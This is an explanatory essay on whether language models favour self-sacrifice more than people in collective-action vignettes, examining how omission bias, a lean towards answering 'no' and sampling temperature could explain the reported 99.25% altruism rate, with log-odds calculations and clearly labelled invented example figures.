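# Do language models favour self-sacrifice more than people do? The evidence from collective-action vignettes and the effect of question wording

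## Collective-action stories, inaction and the word "no"

Psychologists often study moral choice with vignettes, short written stories that end in a choice. Participants say what they would do, or what the person in the story ought to do. Researchers now give the same vignettes to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the models chose self-sacrifice for the good of a group more often than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a press account of that study, reports that the same models also leaned towards doing nothing and towards answering "no". In some stories, either leaning would lead a respondent to choose the generous answer without any generosity.

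### Saving water in a drought

In a collective-action problem, each person gains by not contributing, but everyone does better if all contribute than if none do. Suppose a town of a hundred households is in a drought, and each household would pay $10 to avoid the nuisance of giving up its lawn sprinkler. The water that one household saves is worth $20 to the town, spread evenly, so each household gains 20 cents. A household that saves water therefore ends up $9.80 worse off than if it had kept sprinkling, whatever its neighbours do. But if all hundred save water, each gains $20, which leaves it $10 better off than if none had.

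Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared benefit but leaves the contributing to others. A common example, used in PsyPost's *Trust in leaders, sense of belonging stir people to safeguard common goods* (2013), is a household that runs its sprinklers while its neighbours cut back. Van Vugt's *Central, Individual, or Collective Control?* (2002) describes natural resource management in general as a conflict between users' short-term self-interest and the long-term interest of their community.

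Researchers can study collective-action problems in the field, in games or through written scenarios. Van Vugt and Samuelson (1999), in *The Impact of Personal Metering*, ran a field study with 76 people and a scenario study with 64. The results of both were consistent with their prediction that household water meters encourage saving, especially when people feel a shortage. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, had 7,504 people play a game in groups of four. Each group started with 400 monetary units and had ten rounds to pay for protection. One shared solution cost 160 units and left the group with 240. Four private solutions cost 60 each and left it with 160. A group in which nobody paid enough for either lost everything. Players in such a game choose how much to pay, with something at stake, and are never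 asked whether they "would" contribute.

A vignette reduces a collective-action problem to a single decision. For example, the council has asked households to stop watering their lawns, nobody checks, and your lawn is dying. Would you water it? The altruistic option requires the chooser to give something up to benefit the group or others, which here means letting the lawn die. The sacrifice is imaginary, so the answer is at best what respondents say they would do or approve of.

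The answer also depends on how much the respondent thinks one person's contribution achieves, not only on how much they care about other people. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people underestimated the effect of a single contribution. They considered collective action worthwhile but not individual action, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits was the same. Two people who care equally about their town can thus give opposite answers about the lawn because one of them thinks a single lawn makes no difference. In principle, a model might likewise pick the altruistic option more often than people do just because it estimates the value of a small contribution more realistically.

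### Sacrificial dilemmas, where somebody else pays

These stories are easy to confuse with sacrificial dilemmas, because people describe both as choices about "the greater good". *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) used the best-known sacrificial dilemma, the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. The person who diverts it gives up nothing, so an answer in favour of the five measures willingness to harm one person for the sake of several. It is very weak evidence of whether the respondent would go without a green lawn.

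Zheng and colleagues also studied conflicts between "collective" and "individual" interests, in which the main character, such as a military commander, must decide whether to sacrifice a family member for the greater good. The chooser would suffer a great loss, but someone else would die. The story also lacks the defining feature of a collective-action problem, which is that everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

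The two kinds of story also differ in their default, meaning what happens if the chooser does nothing. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the greater good in a classic sacrificial dilemma requires an act, such as pressing the lever, so a respondent who dislikes acting will look like someone with a principle against killing. In collective-action stories, the altruistic option can require an act, such as giving money to people in greater need, or no act, such as leaving the sprinkler off. The writer of a vignette can therefore choose whether the altruistic option is the default.

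### Omission bias in people

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, define omission bias as a tendency to favour omissions, such as letting someone die, over otherwise equivalent acts, such as killing. They told students about a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but sometimes has fatal side effects, then asked how many deaths from the vaccine they would accept. Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should accept a vaccine that kills up to 9 in 10,000. In the basic version of their second experiment, the average limit for one's own child was about 5.5 in 10,000.

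An earlier experiment in the same paper asked 53 students about a compulsory programme. 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine, and another 57% set the limit between 1 and 8. Some objected to compulsion itself, so not all of this is omission bias. In a further condition, which comes closer to isolating that bias, the researchers specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The share of students who accepted the maximum risk then rose from 9% to 47%. Many of them seem to have been troubled by the thought of causing a death that would not otherwise have happened.

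Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, ran a cleaner test by swapping the outcomes of acting and not acting. Participants imagined an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage and a treatment that removes this risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. They rated both options from the viewpoint of a physician, a patient and a public-health official. In 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) they preferred doing nothing, the riskier option. When the researchers exchanged the two percentages, making treatment the riskier option, participants preferred it in only 3 of 144 comparisons (2%). Fear of brain damage cannot explain the difference, since both options risk the same damage. Here, "omission bias" therefore means a preference for doing nothing that persists when the outcomes are swapped.

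Not everyone shows the bias towards inaction, and it is not very large. Those 19 comparisons came from 48 people, only ten of whom leaned towards the more harmful inaction more often than towards the more harmful act. Ritov and Baron note that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias. The bias towards inaction is stronger in judgments of blame. In another story by Spranca and colleagues, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. Of 57 participants, 37 thought it less immoral to keep quiet while the opponent orders the dressing than to recommend it.

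Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated that experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending, so nobody could compare the act with the omission. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar overall effect, 0.45, but the range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame. Answering "would you?" is a decision, so a strong pull towards inaction on such questions would be unusual by human standards.

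*Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, disputes that the vaccination studies show omission bias. According to Jamison and colleagues, critics also object that the results depend heavily on how researchers ask for the answer. These critics would rather have people choose between "vaccinate" and "not vaccinate" than name a tolerable number of deaths. The objection applies at least as strongly to language models.

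### The answer word

A yes-no bias is a lean towards one answer word, so that rewording the question changes the choice even though the options stay the same. Survey researchers have long known a related bias, acquiescence, which is the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer presents. The same person might agree that taxes are too high and, a few pages later, that they are too low. Acquiescence always runs towards agreement, and it is usually explained by human traits such as politeness or fatigue. Yes-no bias can run towards either word, and the term implies no particular cause. The models in the 2025 comparison leaned towards "no", so "acquiescence" would be the wrong term for their bias.

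In ordinary questions, it is hard to tell a preference for answering "no" from a preference for doing nothing. Four versions of the sprinkler story show why.

| How things stand | Question | What saves water |
|---|---|---|
| The sprinkler is off | Would you turn it on? | "No", and doing nothing |
| The sprinkler runs on a timer | Would you switch it off? | "Yes", and acting |
| The sprinkler is off | Would you leave it off? | "Yes", and doing nothing |
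| The sprinkler runs on a timer | Would you leave it running? | "No", and acting |

The lawn, the reservoir and the cost to the household are the same in every row. Someone who cares about the town saves water in all four rows. Someone who merely prefers to do nothing saves water in the first and third rows, and someone who merely prefers the word "no" saves water in the first and fourth.

Most questions people ask are like those in the first two rows. They name an action (turn it on, switch it off, donate, report a colleague), and answering "no" means not doing it. Questions like "would you leave it off?" are rarer and sound a little odd, so someone writing vignettes in natural English will nearly always make "no" and inaction the same answer without meaning to. In the first row, that answer is also the altruistic one, so a respondent could look altruistic just by leaning towards "no" or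 towards inaction.

Swapping the default does not by itself separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards the word "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 test stories for models, each in two versions with opposite defaults. In one story, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version he is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second he is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so its answers don't express a consistent view about the deer. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias. But "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that only leaned towards the word would give the same answers.

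### Putting a story to a model

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then train it further, typically on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, to produce a chat-tuned model that behaves as a helpful assistant. A chat-tuned model will answer a vignette directly, but a base model only continues text and may follow a question with another question. To test a base model, a researcher therefore has to write out the story, the question and a cue such as "Answer:", and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

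Probabilities lie behind the answers of chat-tuned models as well. For each next word the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random according to those numbers. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a hundred runs of the same prompt will give about sixty times "yes". Researchers call this repeated sampling. The proportion also depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. With two possible answers and a probability *p* for "yes", the chance of drawing "yes" at temperature *T* is

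*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

In the example, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Human samples have no equivalent setting. Some studies don't set the temperature themselves. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a recent paper, entered its dilemmas into the public chat pages and used whatever temperature the providers had set.

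A percentage of model samples therefore measures something different from a percentage of people. If 60% of 285 participants would save water, 171 people said they would and 114 said they would not, so the figure describes disagreement within a population. If 60% of a model's samples favour saving water, one system has answered the same prompt inconsistently. More samples make that figure more precise, and ten thousand would reduce the standard error to half a percentage point, but they do not show how the model would answer the same story in other words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' moral judgments, an effect that resampling with only the first pair of labels would not have shown.

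## The comparison of people and models on nine collective-action stories

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with language models in four studies. In Study 1 they gave 22 vignettes to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the stories that set self-interest against the greater good, the models chose the altruistic option more often than the participants did. In the rest, which set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more often than the participants.

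The paper's abstract gives these findings without percentages. According to Dolan's press account, the 22 stories were 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective-action problems, and the models were OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct, all of them chat-tuned. The percentages for the nine stories come from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, whose reporter interviewed Cheung.

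Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, lists the study among those that used its participants, under the earlier title *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). A "representative" sample on such platforms usually matches the national population on a few characteristics, such as age, sex and ethnicity. People who sign up for paid surveys may still differ from other Americans in how willing they are to make sacrifices for strangers.

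Dolan reports that each of the 285 participants received all 22 stories, which gives about 2,565 human answers to the nine collective-action problems. If half the participants pick the altruistic option in one story, the margin of error on that story's figure is about six percentage points either way.

### What the stories were about

Dolan mentions three topics: whether to save water in a drought, whether to donate to people in greater need, and whether to help a competitor. 404 Media describes another, about someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it.

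Only the drought story clearly fits the strict definition of a collective-action problem. A household that would rather keep its lawn green still benefits if the whole town saves water, so even a selfish one has a reason to support a rule that applies to everyone. People who donate to the poor get no money back no matter how many others donate, and a business that helps a competitor may lose customers. Cheung and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any conflict between self-interest and the greater good. Their 2024 preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, called the same stories "social dilemmas".

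The mixture of stories affects how to interpret excess altruism, the amount by which models pick the altruistic option more often than people do. In a drought story, it could come from a more realistic estimate of what one household achieves. Greater generosity with donations would need another cause, because the recipient benefits from each gift whatever other donors do.

The stories also differ in whether the self-sacrificing choice requires an act or is the default. Donating and helping a competitor normally require an act, while staying in an unpleasant job does not. Saving water may or may not require one. Neither the abstract nor the two press accounts give the number of the nine stories that required an act.

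### Rates by default

According to 404 Media, people picked the altruistic option around half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also picked it about half the time when it required action, but they picked it 99.25% of the time on average when it did not.

| | Altruism requires an act | Altruism requires no act |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | about 50% |
| Four models, average | about 50% | 99.25% |

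On these figures, the extra altruism comes entirely from the stories in which someone who simply disliked taking action would also have given the altruistic answer.

404 Media's article doesn't give a rate for each model, but the average limits how much the rates can differ. If the average weights the four models equally, their rates add up to 397%. No rate can exceed 100%, so the lowest is at least 97%. Models from three companies therefore all picked the altruistic option almost every time when it required nothing.

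The figure of "about half" is much less informative. Four models at 50% each would produce it, and so would two at 100% and two at 0%. Similarly, a model that always donates and never helps the competitor averages 50% across those two stories, as does a human sample in which half the people would do each. The equal averages make a large overall gap unlikely in the stories that required an act, but they don't show that models respond to each story the way people do.

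The temperature setting also affects these percentages. At a temperature of 1, a rate of 99.25% means the model gives the altruistic answer odds of about 132 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2, a model that gives the answer a probability of only 73% would produce the same rate. A low temperature would also push the rates in the other stories towards 0% or 100%, so "about half" could mean that the model always chose the altruistic answer in some stories and never in others. The abstract and the press accounts don't give the temperature that Cheung and colleagues used.

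The two press accounts do not fully agree. Dolan gives donating money and helping a competitor as examples of altruistic answers that the models endorsed more often than people did. Both would normally require an act, and according to 404 Media's figures, the models were no more altruistic than people in such stories. The accounts could both be right if the models were more altruistic than people on those two stories but less so on others that required an act, or if one of the stories had an unusual default, such as help that was already under way. Rates for each story would resolve the discrepancy. Other researchers may be able to calculate them from the study's public repository of code and data, which Huang (2026) lists in the references of *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*.

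### The job example

404 Media's example of the split by default, the story of the unpleasant but useful job, is confused. According to the article, the models behave much like people when asked "do you quit?" but nearly always choose altruism when asked "do you stay?". In both cases, however, the altruistic option is to stay, which requires no act. The questions differ only in wording, and the altruistic answer is "no" to the first and "yes" to the second.

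The writer would have to change the facts to make altruism require an act. For example, someone with a pleasant job could be offered an unpleasant one that would help a lot of people, and have to decide whether to take it.

The 99.25% figure is unlikely to come from a split by question wording, though the mistake raises that possibility. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no". In the job story, this would produce more altruism when the question is "do you quit?" than when it is "do you stay?", but the article reports the opposite. A split by which option is the default fits the preference for inaction that the models showed in the 13 moral dilemmas, and it is how the article describes the result before turning to the example.

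Another illustration in the same article does change the default. In the original version, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem, so helping means leaving the call. In the altered version, the meeting hasn't started and your roommate, who is sitting next to you, asks for help, so helping means staying where you are. But the question is whether you still go to the meeting, so the altruistic choice is both to stay and to answer "no". A model could choose it because of a bias toward inaction or a bias toward the word "no".

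Other research suggests that the default has a small effect on people's choices. Participants who read the family-sacrifice stories of Zheng and colleagues chose the collective interest 46% of the time when it required no act and 38% when it required one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). The choice in those stories is far more painful than letting a lawn die, so the eight-point difference may not carry over to the nine stories. Still, the models' jump from about 50% to 99.25% is around six times as large. There could also be an eight-point difference between the human rates in Study 1, since "around half" covers both 46% and 54%.

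### Advising someone and answering as a participant

Cheung and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. An advice prompt asks a model what someone should do, and a participant prompt asks it to answer as a person taking part in a study. In the drought story, an advice prompt might ask whether a neighbour should water her dying lawn, and a participant prompt might ask the model whether, as a participant, it would water its own.

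Excess altruism means something different in each case. The participant prompt tests how well a model predicts people's answers. Some researchers have proposed using models as stand-ins for people in psychology experiments, and a good stand-in for this sample would choose altruism as often as the sample does. If people choose altruism half the time, a model that chooses it 99% of the time has predicted them badly, even if its answers are admirable. It also misses the disagreement between people, which psychologists often want to study.

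The human rate is not obviously the right target for a model's advice. Many people think they should do more for others than they would do, and an adviser who tells a neighbour to let her lawn die gives up nothing. If participants in Study 1 answered for themselves, some or all of the models' excess over the human rate under advice prompts could come from asking what someone should do instead of what they would do. To separate this effect from a difference between people and models, researchers would need a second group of people to give advice on the same nine stories.

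No prompt makes the model give anything up. A person who reads the drought story can at least imagine losing their own lawn and may have faced something similar, but a model that recommends saving water is asking somebody else to go without. An advice prompt is therefore an even weaker measure of willingness to sacrifice oneself than a hypothetical question put to a person.

There is a reasonable case for more altruistic advice, though. In the drought town, where saving water costs a household $10 and brings every household 20 cents, suppose that *k* households save. Each of them ends up better off by

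0.20*k* − 10 dollars

than if nobody had saved. If all hundred households ask the same assistant, and more than 50 of them follow its advice to save water, those who follow it come out ahead. An assistant that talks to the whole town can solve a problem that no single household can. (The advice works only if few households free-ride on those who follow it.)

This argument applies equally to turning a sprinkler off and to leaving it off. An adviser who accepted it would recommend saving water in both situations, whereas the models favoured altruism about half the time when it required an act and almost always when it didn't. Dolan reports the possibility that developers' efforts to make models helpful and harmless produced the altruistic answers, but this explanation has the same problem. Such training might well make a model more generous, but it would not by itself make that generosity depend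 on which option is the default.

Dolan reports that the preference for inaction and the lean towards "no" appeared under different prompting methods. Neither press account gives separate altruism rates for advice prompts and participant prompts, so the 99.25% could be an average of the two or the rate for only one. If the rate was equally high under both, the models would be failing to distinguish what a person would do from what a person should do.

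Study 1 did not test whether the models' advice changes what people think or do, and Maier told Dolan that the effect of the biased advice on people's judgments remains an open question. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research by Krügel and colleagues which suggests that ChatGPT's advice may affect how users think about moral questions without their noticing.

### Nine stories, one country and four models

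More participants would make the human rates more precise, but showing how people or models respond to other stories would take more stories. If four of the nine stories required no act and five required one, and the share of people choosing altruism typically varied by 20 percentage points from story to story, the average for each group of stories would typically be off by 9 or 10 points. The difference between the two averages would typically be off by about 13 points. An error of that size could easily hide a moderate effect of the default on people, but it would rarely produce a jump of 49 points.

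The models' answers may vary more than that between stories. If a model always gives the same answer to a given story, changing its answer to one of five stories changes its rate by 20 points. The models' rate of "about half" in stories that required an act may therefore depend on the details of two or three vignettes. But all four models chose altruism in nearly every story that required no act, which would be odd if the default had no effect.

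Even so, comparing different stories is a poor way to measure the effect of a default. A story about donating money differs from one about leaving a sprinkler off in what the chooser gives up, who benefits and how much others expect of them, and any of these differences could make the altruistic option more attractive to a model. Reversing the default within each story would isolate the default's effect. According to the abstract, Studies 2 and 3, which tested whether respondents answered consistently, used moral dilemmas instead of collective-action stories.

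The choice of stories can also change the size of a measured bias. Lee and colleagues criticise Cheung and colleagues for taking their moral dilemmas from research on people without an explicit selection procedure. For their own study, Lee and colleagues had a model answer each of 657 stories in the role of five moral philosophers, and kept the 218 in which the philosophers wanted opposite outcomes. Across eight models, the average rate of omission bias was about 30% in those stories, 17% in a random draw from all 657 and 12% in a draw from the rejected stories. A researcher could therefore more than double the measured bias in the same models by choosing harder stories. Nine stories about self-interest could likewise overstate or understate how altruistic models are in general.

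All the human answers came from the United States. If 70% of people in another country chose altruism in both groups of stories, the same model answers would look much less generous. The models would be about 29 points more altruistic than people when altruism required no act, and 20 points less when it did. They would still be sensitive to the default, since that doesn't depend on the human sample.

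The models are also old. Newer versions have replaced all four since Cheung and colleagues published the paper in June 2025. The 2024 preprint reports the same result for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with the same number of participants and stories. These may be loose names for the models in the final paper rather than earlier models, since the preprint's abstract later mentions GPT-4o without having listed it. The preprint is therefore at best weak evidence that the result does not depend on one particular release.

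No rerun of the nine stories on 2026 models appears to have been published. Huang came closest, testing ten models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5, but used 20 items based on 13 stories from the study's moral dilemmas, none of them collective-action problems. Huang found that the form of the question still affected every model's answers and that newer models were not consistently better. These results don't show whether the 99.25% rate holds for current models.

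None of the four models in Study 1 was a reasoning model, which reasons at length before answering. Shirado (2025) reports that one of the four, GPT-4o, is highly cooperative, whereas the reasoning model o1 lowers cooperation in groups over repeated interactions. If this pattern extends to vignettes, reasoning models might choose altruism less often. The effect of the default might also shrink or grow.

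Anyone repeating the experiment now would also have to deal with memorisation. Huang considers it plausible that models encountered the moral dilemmas during training. The study's repository dates from May 2024, and if it contains the nine stories too, newer models may have seen them along with the human answers. New stories, each with a second version that reverses the default, would avoid this problem and show whether the models' altruism depends on the default or on the particular stories Cheung and colleagues chose.

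## How much a preference for inaction could explain

Omission bias may help explain the 99.25% rate of altruistic answers that 404 Media reports for stories in which altruism required no act, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. A respondent who cared no more about the group than people do, but strongly preferred doing nothing, would look very generous in those stories and very selfish in stories in which altruism did require an act. The models did not look very selfish in the second kind of story.

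### Inaction alone

A model that would choose altruism half the time if the default made no difference could also have a preference for doing nothing. If that preference raises the altruistic rate to 99.25% when the sprinkler is off, it should lower the rate to 0.75% when the sprinkler runs on a timer, because the model does nothing 99.25% of the time in both stories.

The reported rate is "about half", which is imprecise but rules out 0.75%. A weaker preference for inaction would not fit either, because a preference of any strength would make the two rates add up to 100%, and the models' rates add up to about 149%.

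Omission bias can still look like altruism in an overall average if the stories where altruism requires an act and those where it doesn't are unevenly mixed. Suppose altruism required no act in six of the nine stories. A model with no special concern for the group but this strong preference for inaction would choose altruism 99.25% of the time in those six and 0.75% of the time in the other three, which averages 66%. People would be at 50%, so a comparison that didn't account for the default would show 16 points of excess altruism. Only the rate of altruistic choices in the stories that require an act rules out this explanation for the four models.

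### Adding a lean towards altruism

The models may prefer inaction and also favour the group more than people do. Estimating both influences requires a rule for combining them. Adding percentage points can give a total above 100% (60% plus 49 points is 109%), so statisticians usually add log-odds.

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. They are 1 at a probability of 50%, about 132 at 99.25%, and about 1/132 at 0.75%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0, 4.89 and −4.89 for the same three probabilities. Log-odds can take any value, so adding to them never produces a probability below 0% or above 100%. Huang fits models' answers with a log-odds formula in which the form of the question shifts the model's underlying view by a fixed amount in one direction or the other.

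Let *A* be the lean towards altruism and *D* the pull towards doing nothing, both in log-odds. The pull adds to the lean when altruism is the default and subtracts from it when altruism requires an act:

*A* + *D* = 4.89 (altruism requires no act)

*A* − *D* = 0 (altruism requires an act)

Adding the two equations gives 2*A* = 4.89, so *A* and *D* are both about 2.44. If the two effects are additive, a log-odds of 2.44 means the models would choose altruism 92% of the time without any influence from the default, compared with 50% for people. The preference for inaction cancels this lean towards altruism when altruism requires acting, and doubles it in log-odds when it doesn't.

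The same calculation gives a pull of about 0.16 for the participants who read the family-sacrifice stories of Zheng and colleagues, so the models' pull of 2.44 is roughly fifteen times as large.

### Altruism only when it requires no act

The additive reading requires two strong influences to happen to be the same size, so that the models end up at the human rate in the stories that require an act. A simpler possibility is that the models really do resemble people in those stories, and are more altruistic than people only when the sacrifice requires no action.

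They might be, because when altruism requires no act, the selfish option is an act that harms others, such as turning on the sprinkler in a drought or quitting a job many people depend on. When altruism requires an act, the selfish option is only a failure to help. An adviser with a firm rule against harming others and an ordinary human attitude to helping them would advise against the selfish act nearly every time and recommend the helpful act about half the time. This adviser would have no preference for inaction as such, so it would not object to quitting a job nobody depends on.

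Dolan reports that, in the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. This counts against explaining the preference by a rule against harm, which should matter much more when the act breaks a rule. It looks more like a general pull towards doing nothing. However, the dilemmas do not set the chooser's own interests against the group's, as the collective-action vignettes do, and a model could treat the two differently.

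The two reported rates cannot show which reading is right, because each reading has two unknowns and so can fit any two rates exactly. The additive reading has *A* and *D*, and the rival reading has a rate for stories that require an act and an increase for stories that don't. The readings differ only in what they predict for other stories.

One such story would have no default. Suppose your contract has ended and you must sign one of two new ones, either for a job you dislike that helps a lot of people or for a pleasant job that helps nobody. Both options require an act, so a preference for inaction favours neither. The additive reading predicts that the models would choose the useful job 92% of the time. If the models are more altruistic only when altruism requires no act, they should choose the useful job about as often as people do.

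A story with nothing altruistic at stake would also help test the additive reading. Suppose your employer will move you to an equally pleasant and useful post unless you object. The additive reading predicts that the models would let the move go ahead about 92% of the time, since their preference for inaction would be just as strong. An adviser with only a rule against harm would have no reason to prefer either option.

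### How fragile the 92% is

Even if the additive reading is right, the estimate of 92% is much less certain than it looks, because log-odds change very quickly near 100%. If the models' rate had been 97% instead of 99.25%, the lean would fall from 2.44 to 1.74, which corresponds to 85%. If it had been 99.9%, the lean would correspond to 97%. A few answers in a hundred can therefore move the estimate by 12 points. The vagueness of "about half" matters less, since the estimate is 90% if it means 40% and 93% if it means 60%.

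The 99.25% is also an average, and three of the four models could have chosen altruism every time. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so the calculation would give no finite answer for those three. The averages could also hide differences between models when altruism requires an act. For example, two models could both choose altruism 99.25% of the time when it requires no act, but when it requires one, the first could choose it 90% of the time and the second 10%, which averages 50%. The first model would have a lean of 97% and a modest pull towards inaction (1.34), while the second would have a lean of 79% and a very strong pull (3.54).

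The estimates of *A* and *D* also depend on the sampling temperature. Halving it doubles the log-odds of both answers, and so doubles both estimates. If the researchers sampled at 0.5, the same models would have a lean of 1.22, or 77%, at a temperature of 1.

The rule for combining the two influences also matters. Psychologists often use a processing tree, which treats an answer as the result of a chain of steps, each with its own probability. Two different trees can reproduce the two rates. In one, the model does nothing automatically 49% of the time and otherwise decides on the merits, choosing the altruistic option in 98.5% of those cases. In the other, it chooses the altruistic option outright 49% of the time and does nothing in 98.5% of the remaining cases, whatever the consequences.

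| How the influences combine | Altruism rate with no pull towards inaction |
|---|---|
| The log-odds add | 92% |
| Inaction comes first, then altruism | 98.5% |
| Altruism comes first, then inaction | 75% |

All three versions reproduce 99.25% and 50% exactly. The last figure assumes that a model without a pull towards inaction would split the remaining cases evenly. The estimates of excess altruism range from 25 to 48 percentage points, and the two rates alone can't show which is right.

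These calculations also assume that the two groups of stories are equally persuasive apart from the default. If the case for altruism were 1 unit of log-odds stronger for the models in the stories that required no act, the pull towards inaction would be 1.94 instead of 2.44, and the lean would be 95% in those stories and 87% in the others. If the difference were 4.89, there would be no pull towards inaction. The human rates suggest that people found the two groups about equally persuasive. This makes a huge difference unlikely for models but does not rule it out, since a model might give a great deal of weight to drought and very little to a competitor's business.

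### The word "no"

Some or all of the apparent pull towards inaction could be a pull towards the word "no", since the two coincide in ordinary questions. Let *W* be the pull towards "no", again in log-odds. It adds to the altruistic answer when that answer is "no" and subtracts when it is "yes". If all nine stories ended in ordinary questions, the equations become

*A* + *D* + *W* = 4.89 (the altruistic answer is "no")

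*A* − *D* − *W* = 0 (the altruistic answer is "yes")

The lean towards altruism is still 2.44, because *D* and *W* cancel together. But the equations give only the sum of *D* and *W*, which is also 2.44, so the models could have a strong pull towards inaction and none towards "no", the opposite, or any mixture. More participants, more samples or more stories with ordinary questions would not separate the two, because *D* and *W* would still always appear together.

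Rewording a single question would help a lot in separating a pull towards inaction from a pull towards the word "no". If altruism is the default in a story and the question is reworded so that the altruistic answer is "yes", the log-odds of altruism become *A* + *D* − *W*. The models should then choose altruism 99.25% of the time if the pull is entirely towards inaction, 92% if it is half towards inaction and half towards the word, and 50% if it is entirely towards the word.

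A pull towards "no" as large as 2.44 seems unlikely. It would produce a gap of 84 percentage points between opposite wordings of an evenly balanced question. In the study's everyday stories, the models' gaps ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media. A pull that large is still possible, because the gap shrinks when a model is already close to 0% or 100% on a story.

### Four questions about one job

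Psychologists have faced a similar problem with sacrificial dilemmas, where reluctance to act looks like an objection to killing. According to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of ways to measure moral decisions, Gawronski and colleagues responded with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. *Beyond Trolleyology* explains that researchers write four variants of each dilemma, varying whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. The preference for inaction is people's tendency not to act regardless of the variant.

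Separating the effects of altruism, inaction and the word "no" takes four questions, like those about the sprinkler. The job story from 404 Media's article works well if we add a second version with the opposite default. In the story, you dislike your job, but it helps a lot of people. In the first version, you haven't resigned, so you stay if you do nothing. In the second, you have already resigned and will leave on Friday unless you withdraw your resignation.

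| If you do nothing | Question | Altruistic answer | Log-odds of altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| You stay | Do you quit? | "No" (no act) | *A* + *D* + *W* |
| You stay | Do you stay? | "Yes" (no act) | *A* + *D* − *W* |
| You leave | Do you withdraw your resignation? | "Yes" (an act) | *A* − *D* − *W* |
| You leave | Do you let it stand? | "No" (an act) | *A* − *D* + *W* |

The altruistic outcome is the same in every row: you keep the job.

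Suppose a researcher puts each question to a model many times and gets the following results. **These percentages are invented to show the calculation, and no model produced them.**

| Question | Altruistic answers (invented) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Do you quit? | 95% | 2.94 |
| Do you stay? | 80% | 1.39 |
| Do you withdraw your resignation? | 28% | −0.94 |
| Do you let it stand? | 65% | 0.62 |

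The lean towards altruism is the average of the four log-odds, because each pull appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus:

*A* = (2.94 + 1.39 − 0.94 + 0.62) / 4 = 1.00

For the pull towards inaction, the researcher adds the two rows in which altruism requires no act, subtracts the two in which it requires one, and divides by four:

*D* = (2.94 + 1.39 + 0.94 − 0.62) / 4 = 1.16

For the pull towards "no", the researcher adds the rows in which the altruistic answer is "no", subtracts the rows in which it is "yes", and again divides by four:

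*W* = (2.94 + 0.62 − 1.39 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78

Without a preference for action or inaction, this model would choose altruism 73% of the time. If people also had no such preference on the same four questions, the model would choose altruism 23 percentage points more often than they would.

Asking fewer questions would give misleading results. With only the two ordinary questions ("Do you quit?" and "Do you withdraw your resignation?"), a researcher would still find a lean of 1.00, but would estimate the pull towards inaction at 1.94, two thirds too high, because that figure would include the pull towards "no". With only "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?", the researcher would estimate the pull towards "no" correctly, but would mistake some inaction for altruism and put the lean at 2.17, or 90%.

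The invented numbers also show why percentages can mislead. The pull towards "no" is the same size under both defaults, but it produces a gap of 15 percentage points between "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" and one of 37 points between the two questions about the resignation. Huang found the same pattern in real answers, with the two wordings giving nearly the same result when a model had a firm view and very different results when it was undecided. A researcher who used only stories in which models are almost certain could wrongly conclude that the models have no bias.

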